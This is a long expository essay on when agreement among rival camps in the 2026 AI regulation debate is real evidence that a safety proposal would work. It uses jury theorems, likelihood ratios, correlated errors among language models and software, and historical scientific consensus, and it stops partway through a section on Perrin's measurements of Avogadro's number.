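# When agreement across rival camps is real evidence about AI safety proposals

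## What it means for opposing camps to agree

In June and July 2026, the heads of three competing AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, each published a plan for regulating their industry. The plans overlapped a good deal. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) before release. All three also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

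No such body has yet operated, so there is no record of how well it works. Many of the people who have to form a view on the proposal, including legislators and voters, also lack the training to judge its technical merits, but they can see who supports it. Several competitors asking for the same rule looks like a better sign than one company asking for it alone, and agreement among companies, their critics, governments and researchers looks better still. It is hard to say when this inference is correct.

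The summer plans give some reason for caution. They appeared within five weeks of one another, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that Washington twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the same period. Executives who face the same government might write similar plans whatever they privately think of outside testing. By September their companies were discussing a joint standards body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN, traced those talks to an essay Hassabis published in July, so to that extent the companies were agreeing with one person's proposal.

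### Four camps, none of them united

A camp is a group whose members share interests, training or commitments that shape what they say about AI safety. The debate has roughly four camps: developers who build frontier models, critics who campaign against the developers' methods, governments that might regulate them, and researchers who study the technology and its effects. Each label covers people who disagree with one another.

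Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) found that each AI developer executive's essay contained a different theory of the danger. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Ten days later Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that openly downloadable models help defenders, and he rallied Google, OpenAI and others to sign a letter supporting such models. Amodei then called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips. Employees do not always share their chief executives' positions. More than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington that month to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

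Some critics worry most about biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs, which people already live with, while others worry most about catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, described a "fuzzy split" of this kind among scholars who work on AI policy, though they suspected that both sides overstate it.

A government's position on AI safety can change after an election or within a single administration. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts what two American vice presidents said at international AI summits. Kamala Harris promised in 2023 to address the full spectrum of AI risk, while J.D. Vance said in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Yet in May 2026, Vance's administration arranged to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's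 *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026).

Bommasani knew of no established process for researchers to form a scientific consensus on AI policy, and wanted NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to start one. He also conceded that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that the industry is represented in its leadership. Some people also belong to more than one camp. Charlotte Stix was a doctoral student when she wrote her paper with Maas, and she was also coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time.

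All this makes camps hard to count. A headline that four camps support a measure may be based on the support of one executive, one campaign group, one agency and a few academics whose conference the executive's company helps to fund.

### Diagnosis, remedy and mechanism

Even when the right people agree, they may agree on little. Suppose an AI model can guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus, and a developer, a campaign group and a health ministry all say this is a serious danger. They agree on the problem, but that doesn't commit them to any particular action. The campaign group may want the developer to withdraw the model, while the developer may prefer to filter its answers.

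Suppose that all three back the same measure, a test by outside biologists before release. They agree on the remedy, but each may have a different explanation of how the test would make anyone safer. The developer expects the biologists to find dangerous answers that engineers can then remove. The campaign group expects a bad result to give a regulator grounds for blocking the model. The ministry wants early warning so that hospitals and vaccine makers can prepare. The developer's explanation fails if users can easily undo the engineers' fix. The campaign group's fails if no regulator has the power to block a model, and the ministry's fails if the warning comes a week before release.

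Agreement on the mechanism would mean that all three gave the same account of how the test reduces the risk. This is the most demanding kind of agreement and the most useful to an outsider, because people can check whether the shared account is right. If all three say the test works by prompting lasting fixes, someone can retest the model after a fix and see whether the dangerous answers return.

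The plans of summer 2026 agree closely on the diagnosis, since each points to near-term security risks from cyberattacks to bioweapons. They agree in outline on the remedy, but differ on what should happen when a model fails a test. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews, and Axios reported that he would make passing a condition of entry to the American market only after the tests had proved "effective and robust". The joint body that the three companies went on to plan would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A test backed by a legal veto keeps a dangerous model off the market, but a voluntary test does so only if the company heeds the result when it has the most to lose by doing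 so. Brookings, a Washington think tank, saw this gap and urged the G7 governments to accept the industry's offer of standards but make it enforceable.

### Agreeing without the same reasons

People can legitimately back the same measure for different reasons, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that much of law depends on this. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gave the name "incompletely theorized agreements" to cases in which people settle on a result, with modest reasons for it, and leave their deeper disagreements alone. For example, one person may vote for a statute protecting endangered species because she believes humans owe something to nature, another because he thinks those species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because she hopes some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

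That form interested Sunstein most, but he described two others. People may share a general principle but disagree about cases, as when everybody condemns murder but many disagree about abortion. Or they may share a mid-level rule, such as that government must not discriminate by race, while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and what it forbids. The consensus on "independent testing" seems closer to the murder case than to the endangered species. The camps agree on the phrase but disagree about who should test, against what standard and with what consequence. Sunstein noticed the same pattern in the founding of American regulatory agencies. Legislators agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and people who were not part of the agreement had to work out what the words required.

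Agreement across camps has real political benefits, because it lets people who must go on living together act without first settling questions they may never settle, and without attacking one another's deepest commitments. Stix and Maas recommended this approach for AI policy wherever a disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. They cited the scientists who stayed united on concrete policy goals in opposing anti-ballistic missile systems, and so helped to prepare the 1972 treaty limiting them. Their case rests on the explicit assumption that a community has more influence on policy when it presents a united front.

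Influence is not the same as being right, however. Sunstein observes that people can be right without a theory, just as anyone knows that dropped objects fall without knowing why. But people know this from watching many objects fall. Nobody has watched a frontier AI standards body prevent a disaster, so supporters have no such experience to base their shared verdict on. Its credibility therefore depends more on their reasons, which an incompletely theorized agreement leaves out.

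### What an endorsement is worth

A likelihood ratio makes the idea of "carrying weight" more exact. It is the probability of an observation if some claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. Let the claim be that outside testing would prevent serious misuse, and let the observation be that three rival companies endorse it. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would all endorse an effective scheme 80 percent of the time and an ineffective one 40 percent of the time:

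0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2

A ratio of 2 doubles the odds. Someone who gave the scheme even odds of working should now put them at two to one, or a probability of about 67 percent.

The second number, the chance that the companies would endorse an ineffective scheme, matters more, and people tend to forget it. If the companies would endorse an ineffective scheme as readily as an effective one, perhaps because they face pressure from a regulator, the ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence. The ratio can even fall below 1. Companies may prefer an ineffective scheme to an effective one that delays their products, and if they would be twice as likely to endorse the ineffective one, their support should halve the odds that the scheme works. *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Boaz Miller, 2013) recounts a similar argument, made without numbers, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He argued that a second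 person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers, who would repeat whatever the guru taught, add nothing to the guru's own word. A family of mathematical results called jury theorems addresses how much evidence several partly independent verdicts provide together.

The ratio also depends on whether the claim is that a measure will be adopted or that it will work. Agreement among powerful parties bears far more directly on adoption. In July Kahn (2026) saw momentum building for a self-regulatory body for AI like the one that oversees American securities brokers. By mid-September OpenAI was saying publicly that it was working with its rivals on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary White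 House accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), and in December the signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Someone who predicted adoption from the July agreement would have done well. But none of these events shows that an auditor can recognize a dangerous model, and Kahn had asked whether the original proposal was any good.

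Agreement can help make a measure effective, as well as likely to be adopted, when the measure works only if the parties cooperate. Outside testers, for example, need the company to give them the model. Agreement helps secure that access, but the testers still have to know what to look for.

### When consensus indicates knowledge

Philosophers have asked a similar question about science, which is when an outsider may infer from experts' agreement that the experts know what they are talking about. Their answers concern beliefs, so they apply when camps agree that a measure would work, but not when they merely agree to support it.

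Aviezer Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, treats a consensus as an event that needs explaining. Possible explanations include shared knowledge, fear, common interest and shared ideology. Tucker argues that knowledge is a better explanation than the others when the consensus is uncoerced, "uniquely heterogeneous" and large. The first condition excludes cases like Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko, whose opponents risked the Gulag. The second means that the people who agree share nothing else that could explain their agreement, much as the subjects of a controlled experiment should share only the treatment. The third makes it less likely that they agree by accident. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes an example from Tucker's later book in which the four scientists who agree are a professor, her assistant, her former student and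 a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure, so their ties to her could explain their agreement.

Agreement among three chief executives does poorly by this standard. The group is small, its members all sell frontier models, and they wrote under pressure from a government with power over their products. A consensus that also included hostile critics, officials from several countries and academics without industry funding would do much better.

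Agreement across rival camps might still mislead. Miller, building on work by Miriam Solomon, objects that different biases can happen to push different people toward the same view. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists held that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and accepted physiology suggested that no bacterium could survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to welcome a one-time cure in place of the antacids that patients took for years. These influences had little to do with one another, but all of them favored the wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Tucker thinks such coincidences are improbable and has published a rebuttal. Miller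 replies that people with many interests and opinions are almost bound to agree on something. Miller's argument seems stronger for AI policy. Without knowing whether outside tests work, a developer might favor them to head off a stricter law, a critic to slow releases, and a government to get an early look at the models.

Agreement between rival camps is somewhat more reassuring when they disagree on neighboring questions. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little dissent can make a consensus better evidence, because we would expect unanimity if everyone had simply deferred to the majority. He has also argued that experts' agreement on one theory counts for more when they disagree about others in the same field. By that reasoning, the open split between Hassabis and Amodei over government power is a modest sign that neither merely copied the other, though it doesn't rule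 out a pressure that influenced both.

Miller's own account considers the evidence as well as the people who agree. He sets three conditions, each a matter of degree. The parties must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms; varied lines of evidence must appear to converge; and the group must be socially diverse. He cites the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo as a failure of the first condition because, on one scholar's reading, delegates reached consensus by keeping terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. He defends the third with a thought experiment in which studies of several kinds all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for every one of them.

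Jacob Stegenga disputes the third condition. As Miller reports in a later survey, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga holds that rigorous methods of weighing evidence can suffice without social diversity, and that too much diversity can hinder them. That may be true of a field with such methods. But much of the basic evidence in AI safety is still missing, so an outsider has more need to know who paid for the studies.

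Miller's first two conditions also help sort the different reasons that camps give for supporting the same measure. Epidemiologists and toxicologists reason differently about whether a chemical causes cancer, but they are answering the same question, and each makes the other's answer more credible. The three friends of endangered species are each answering a different question. A plant's potential to yield a medicine is no evidence that humans owe anything to nature. A developer and its critics may both support outside testing, but their different reasons strengthen the case for its effectiveness only if both bear on whether the tests catch dangerous models and whether anyone then stops the release.

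## How shared causes change the weight of agreement

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem that makes the ordinary trust in agreement precise. Suppose a jury must choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct. The jurors judge independently, and each has the same chance of being right, which is better than one half. Condorcet proved that as the jury grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time in a jury of three, 75 percent in a jury of 11, and 98 percent in a jury of 101.

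Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists five conditions behind this result: voters are equally able, they do better than chance, they are independent, each picks exactly one option, and there are exactly two options. Later writers have loosened several of these. For example, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) explain in *More, better or different?* that voters may differ in ability, provided that their average ability stays above one half by some fixed margin.

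The requirement that voters do better than chance is harder to relax. If each juror is right only 40 percent of the time, a jury of 101 reaches the correct verdict about 2 percent of the time, and a larger jury is even more likely to be wrong. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) proves that, for large groups of independent voters of varying ability, the theorem's conclusion has probability zero for someone who starts with no lean toward thinking voters competent or incompetent. People who invoke the theorem therefore need a reason to think the voters know the subject, and AI safety measures have little track record to provide one.

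The theorem requires conditional independence, which means that once we know which verdict is correct, knowing one juror's vote doesn't help us predict another's. Good jurors' votes still tend to match under this condition, because all of them respond to the truth.

### How many voters a group is worth

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a version of the theorem survives some dependence. His version uses the average correlation between pairs of votes, which is 0 when two votes have no connection beyond the truth and 1 when they always match. As Arrhenius and Markström restate it, a majority of n voters is right with probability at least

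d² ÷ (σ² + d²)

where d is the number of correct votes we expect beyond half, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, a measure of how far that number swings from case to case. Votes that go wrong together make the swings larger and the guarantee weaker. Negative correlation, where one voter tends to be right when another is wrong, strengthens it.

If every voter is right with probability p and the average correlation is r, we can rewrite the guarantee as

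(p − ½)² ÷ [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m], with m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

m is the effective number of voters, since n correlated voters get the same guarantee as m independent ones. Survey statisticians use the same formula to discount interviews with people who resemble one another. At r = 0.1, ten voters count as about 5.3 independent ones, a hundred as 9.2, and a thousand as 9.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is ten here. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time, Ladha's guarantee approaches 100 percent as more independent voters are added, but at r = 0.1 it never rises above 85 percent.

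Karge illustrates correlation between votes with a model that jury theorists often use, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is exactly as able as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². Even a correlation of 0.1 therefore means that each voter copies the leader just under a third of the time.

The same model also shows that the effective number is not enough on its own to judge a group's reliability. Suppose again that the voters and the leader are each right 80 percent of the time. If voters copy the leader 30 percent of the time, then when the leader is wrong each voter is still right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the majority of a large enough group still gets the answer right. If they copy the leader 40 percent of the time, that probability falls to 0.48, and the majority of a large group fails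 whenever the leader does, one time in five. The correlation between voters rises only from 0.09 to 0.16, but the group goes from correcting the leader's errors to repeating them.

### Dependence without contact

Voters can be dependent without copying anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the causal network in which people form their opinions, including the evidence they have all seen. If a developer, a campaign group, a ministry and a university laboratory all read the same report on how well outside testers find dangerous behavior in AI models, and the report contains a mistake, all four may reach the same wrong conclusion without speaking to one another.

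Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Condorcet's model is correct only if the truth is the latest common cause of the jurors' votes. In a trial, the latest common cause is usually the body of evidence. Extra jurors help the group interpret that evidence correctly, but if the evidence is misleading, a correct interpretation leads to the wrong verdict. The group's chance of being right therefore has a limit below certainty, however many jurors are added.

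Holding all the common causes fixed, along with the truth, can restore independence, but it can also break Condorcet's other premise, competence. Among juries that see the same misleading fingerprint, for example, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but the typical juror does worse than chance. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. People who cite the theorem in favor of a consensus usually assume both.

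### Four camps and one proposal

An example with invented figures shows how much a common cause can change the weight of agreement. Suppose that developers, critics, governments and researchers each endorse a sound safety proposal with probability 0.6 and an unsound one with probability 0.2. Suppose too that one proposal in five is sound, so a new proposal has a 20 percent chance of being sound before any endorsements are known.

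Each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. When the camps are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply, so four endorsements have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves this multiplication rule for any series of independent checks. The four endorsements raise the odds in the proposal's favor from 1:4 to 81:4, a probability of about 95 percent.

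Now add a 30 percent chance of a shared pressure that makes all four camps endorse the proposal whatever its quality. It might be a frightening incident, after which no organization wants to oppose a safety measure in public. The chance that all four endorse a sound proposal becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6⁴ = 0.391

and the chance that all four endorse an unsound one becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2⁴ = 0.301

The ratio falls from 81 to about 1.3, and the probability that the proposal is sound rises only from 20 percent to about 24. Someone who sees the four endorsements should be 94 percent sure that the pressure was present. One endorsement, with the other camps' views unknown, would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 1.6 and a probability of 29 percent. Learning of the other three lowers the estimate because the pressure explains them better than the proposal's soundness does.

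Even a much smaller risk of pressure greatly weakens the evidence. At 1 percent, the ratio for four endorsements is about 12 and the probability about 75 percent. The effective number of voters barely reflects this, because it depends on the average correlation across all cases, and unanimity is unusual. The camps' verdicts on unsound proposals have a correlation of about 0.04, so the four camps count as roughly 3.6 independent ones. But independent camps would all endorse an unsound proposal only about once in 600 times, while the pressure operates once in 100. When all four do endorse an unsound proposal, pressure is therefore usually the reason.

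Suppose instead that three camps endorse the proposal and one opposes it. Nobody opposes a proposal under this pressure, so the dissent proves that the pressure was absent. The 30 percent drops out of the calculation, and the ratio is

(0.6³ × 0.4) ÷ (0.2³ × 0.8) = 13.5

In this model a divided verdict is about ten times stronger as evidence than a unanimous one.

| Chance of shared pressure | Verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the proposal is sound |
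|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four endorse | 81 | 95% |
| 1% | Four endorse | 12 | 75% |
| 30% | Four endorse | 1.3 | 24% |
| 30% | Three endorse, one opposes | 13.5 | 77% |

However, dissent makes the remaining agreement more credible only if the pressure would have silenced the dissenter. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of pressure that can reach developers, governments and researchers but not the critics, who always judge for themselves. If a developer opposes the proposal and the others endorse it, the ratio is still 13.5. If the critics oppose it and the others endorse it, the pressure may well explain the three endorsements, and the ratio falls to about 0.7. The proposal is then less likely to be sound than before anyone spoke.

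An endorsement from the critics is correspondingly more valuable in this version. If all four camps endorse the proposal, the ratio is about 4.4, compared with 1.3 when the pressure could affect every camp, and the probability is about 53 percent. An endorsement from one camp known to be free of the pressure is stronger evidence than endorsements from several camps that may be subject to it.

### Unanimity that is too good to be true

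*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studied tests that usually work but occasionally enter a hidden failure state, in which the results agree for a reason unrelated to the truth. As matching results accumulate, the failure state becomes a better explanation than the hypothesis under test, and confidence in that hypothesis falls.

Their main example is a police line-up. Based on an experiment with witnesses to a simulated crime, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness then picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches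 95 percent, however many witnesses agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital crimes, had to acquit a defendant whom it unanimously found guilty. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favor. For their calculation, they borrowed error rates from modern juries and picked an arbitrary figure for how a biased court would vote. They concede that real judges talked to one another, so the exact curves are probably wrong. The calculation shows that the rule could have had a sound statistical basis, but not that it did.

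The effect disappears under several conditions, which may matter more than the effect itself to anyone judging an actual consensus. If there is no failure state, each additional endorsement from a camp that does better than chance makes the proposal more credible. If the failure state is rare enough for the size of the group, unanimity is again the strongest evidence for the proposal. In the four-camp example, four endorsements outweigh a three-to-one split when the chance of pressure is below about 0.9 percent. For a larger group, the pressure would have to be even rarer.

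The pressure may also carry some information about the proposal. Gunn and colleagues work through the case of a Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. Some potters contaminated their clay in a way that makes a test for British origin come out positive. If both countries had equally many such potters, a long run of positive results leaves the probability that the pot is British at 50 percent. If 80 percent of contaminated pots are British, the probability ends at 80 percent. Sound proposals could likewise attract pressure more often than unsound ones, if officials and journalists rallied mainly behind measures that had survived expert scrutiny. With a 30 percent chance of pressure for sound proposals and a 10 percent chance for unsound ones, four endorsements have a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the test still discriminates slightly under contamination, confidence dips and later climbs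 back toward certainty, although this may take a great many results.

Finally, the direction of the pressure matters. If there is a 30 percent chance of a pressure that makes every camp oppose the proposal, four endorsements rule out that pressure, and the ratio returns to 81. This is one reason an endorsement against a party's own interests can carry extra weight.

Independent judges make separate mistakes, so some dissent is normal even among good ones. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often a user who consults several AI models should expect them to disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, but at least two advisers take each side in about 61 percent of cases. If a real panel divides less often than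 this baseline predicts, and neither easy questions nor unequal ability explains the gap, Sasahara and colleagues treat the gap as evidence of dependence.

If the four camps were independent, they would all endorse a sound proposal only 13 percent of the time, and they would all endorse about one in 37 proposals overall. With the 30 percent chance of pressure, they would all endorse nearly one in three. An observer who followed many proposals could therefore detect the pressure from how often support was unanimous, without knowing which proposals were sound.

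### Followers who would have objected

Followers who repeat whatever their guru teaches are an extreme case of a shared cause. Alvin Goldman used this example in a 2001 paper on how laypeople can choose between experts, and called such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Once the guru has endorsed a claim, a follower's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence, and neither do a thousand such endorsements together. Goldman concluded that a layperson cannot settle a dispute between experts just by counting who is on each side.

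David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have replied that real followers are rarely so passive. People choose whom to follow, and when someone who is good at choosing follows a leader, that is evidence that the leader is reliable. Many followers also keep checking what they hear, and would object to a claim that conflicted with something they knew. Their silence or assent is therefore some evidence for the claim, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

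Suppose a campaign group considers a proposal only after developers have endorsed it. The group endorses every sound proposal it considers, but its engineers catch only half of the unsound ones. Its endorsement therefore has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Multiplying this by the developers' ratio of 3 gives 6, compared with 9 for two independent camps with ratios of 3 each. If the engineers caught four in five unsound proposals, the group's ratio would be 5, and its endorsement would be stronger evidence than that of an independent camp with a ratio of 3.

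The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Goldman's argument already gives credit to a follower who would have objected to a false claim, since that follower is more likely to endorse true claims than false ones. Coady and Lackey argue persuasively that many people do some checking, and Goldman is right that a follower who does none adds no evidence. To tell which kind of follower an organization is, an outsider can look for times it rejected something its usual allies supported. An organization with no such record may have good judgment and allies it has had no reason to oppose, but its endorsement gives an outsider little evidence.

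### Measuring independence

To measure how often people go wrong together, researchers need many questions with known answers. Computer programs provide many such questions, while policy disputes provide hardly any. Some engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority's output. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

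Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

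Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The difficulty of the problem seems to have caused these shared faults. Several students made the same subtle mistakes in mathematics. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. A shared classroom does not explain the pattern, because the common faults that the researchers first analyzed all involved programs from both universities. The researchers did not blame the specification either, since an earlier experiment had helped to clean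 it up. Camps with no contact and no shared interests could also make the same mistake about AI, if some feature of the technology misleads almost everyone who thinks about it.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that some of these critics misstated what the researchers did. The researchers had originally concluded, from one small program, that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. They had not claimed that it never works.

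Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. Across tools and languages, many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

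Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that had failed more than 10,000 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting could not correct errors when at least two members failed on the same case.

Different language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four possible answers to each question, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would match 33 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent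 by chance.

Language models from the same company made more similar errors. Surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and architectures. Outsiders tend to rely on the most capable judges, but among language models, the most capable have the most overlap in their remaining errors. Human experts may not behave the same way, but the finding counts against assuming that a panel becomes more independent as its members become more expert.

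Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth

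9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72 percent, almost exactly the score of its best member. By a rougher estimate, panels of human annotators were worth about twice as many independent judges as the models were.

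When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. When they disagreed, the majority was wrong about 37 percent of the time. Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would have been with independent errors, but it was still better evidence than a split, so the reversal that Gunn and colleagues described did not occur. Shared causes often make agreement weaker evidence without making it suspicious, and an outsider needs a specific reason to suspect a common pressure before preferring a divided verdict to a unanimous one.

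A large panel can also do worse than one good member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent of them the vote missed an answer that some model had right. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

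An obvious remedy is to choose judges that differ more from one another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helps less than people assume. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two judges accept false claims, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

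Choosing a less similar partner lowers r, but the rate of shared false acceptance may not fall if that partner is also wrong more often. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the same activity. Similarly, a coalition that recruits a rival camp for variety gains little if that camp understands the proposal poorly.

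Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no answer key. They gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. An outsider can try something similar with political camps by looking for occasions when the same organizations welcomed two measures that could not both be right. But the check has a serious limitation. It misses a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

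## Atoms and hormone therapy, two agreements in science

Old scientific agreements are useful because later work showed whether they were right. Around 1908, physicists who studied very different phenomena got similar figures for the number of molecules in a given amount of matter, and the figures held up. By about 1990, epidemiologists who had followed different groups of women mostly agreed that taking hormones after menopause cut the risk of heart disease by almost half. A large trial then found no such benefit.

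### Counting molecules

Chemists had used atoms in their reasoning for most of the nineteenth century, but they knew only the relative weights of different atoms. The French physicist Jean Perrin pointed out in his Nobel lecture that the laws of chemistry would be the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller (Perrin, 1926, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*). To weigh a single molecule, physicists needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a standard quantity such as 32 grams of oxygen. Estimates from the theory of gases ran from 4 × 10²³ to 12 × 10²³ and depended on simplifying assumptions, for example that molecules are spheres.

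Perrin's best-known method starts from the fact that air thins with altitude. A gas with heavier molecules thins more quickly. At 0°C the density of oxygen halves every 5 kilometers, while hydrogen, whose molecules are one-sixteenth as heavy, takes 80 kilometers. Perrin supposed that microscopic grains in water would behave like enormous molecules and form a miniature atmosphere.

To make the grains, he dissolved a resin called gamboge in alcohol and added water, so that the resin came out as tiny spheres. He then sorted the spheres by size in a centrifuge. Months of daily work on a kilogram of gamboge yielded a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains. He measured their size and density to find their effective weight w, which is their weight minus the buoyancy of the water. Finally he let the grains settle and counted them at different levels, using a microscope that focused on one thin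 layer at a time. If n₀ and n are the counts at two levels a height h apart, then

ln(n₀ ÷ n) = Nwh ÷ RT

where T is the temperature and R is a constant known from ordinary gases. Everything except N can be measured. In Perrin's most careful run, the number of grains halved every 6 thousandths of a millimeter, so each grain had more than 800 million times the effective weight of an oxygen molecule. This gave N = 6.8 × 10²³.

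A second method uses the grains' movement. Grains in a liquid jitter without stopping, a phenomenon called Brownian motion, and Albert Einstein worked out in 1905 how far they should travel if collisions with molecules cause it. For a grain of radius a in a liquid of viscosity ζ, the average squared displacement in one direction over a time t should be

(RT ÷ N) × t ÷ (3πζa)

Perrin and his students marked where a grain was at the start and end of a fixed interval, such as a minute, and measured the straight-line distance between the marks, ignoring the tangled path in between. After about 3,000 such measurements, they solved the equation for N and got 7.05 × 10²³, according to the philosopher Klodian Coko (Coko, *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*).

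In *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, Perrin (1909) compared his results with values that other physicists had derived from electricity, light and radioactivity. The table lists some of them, with errors that could have affected each.

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ | Possible sources of error |
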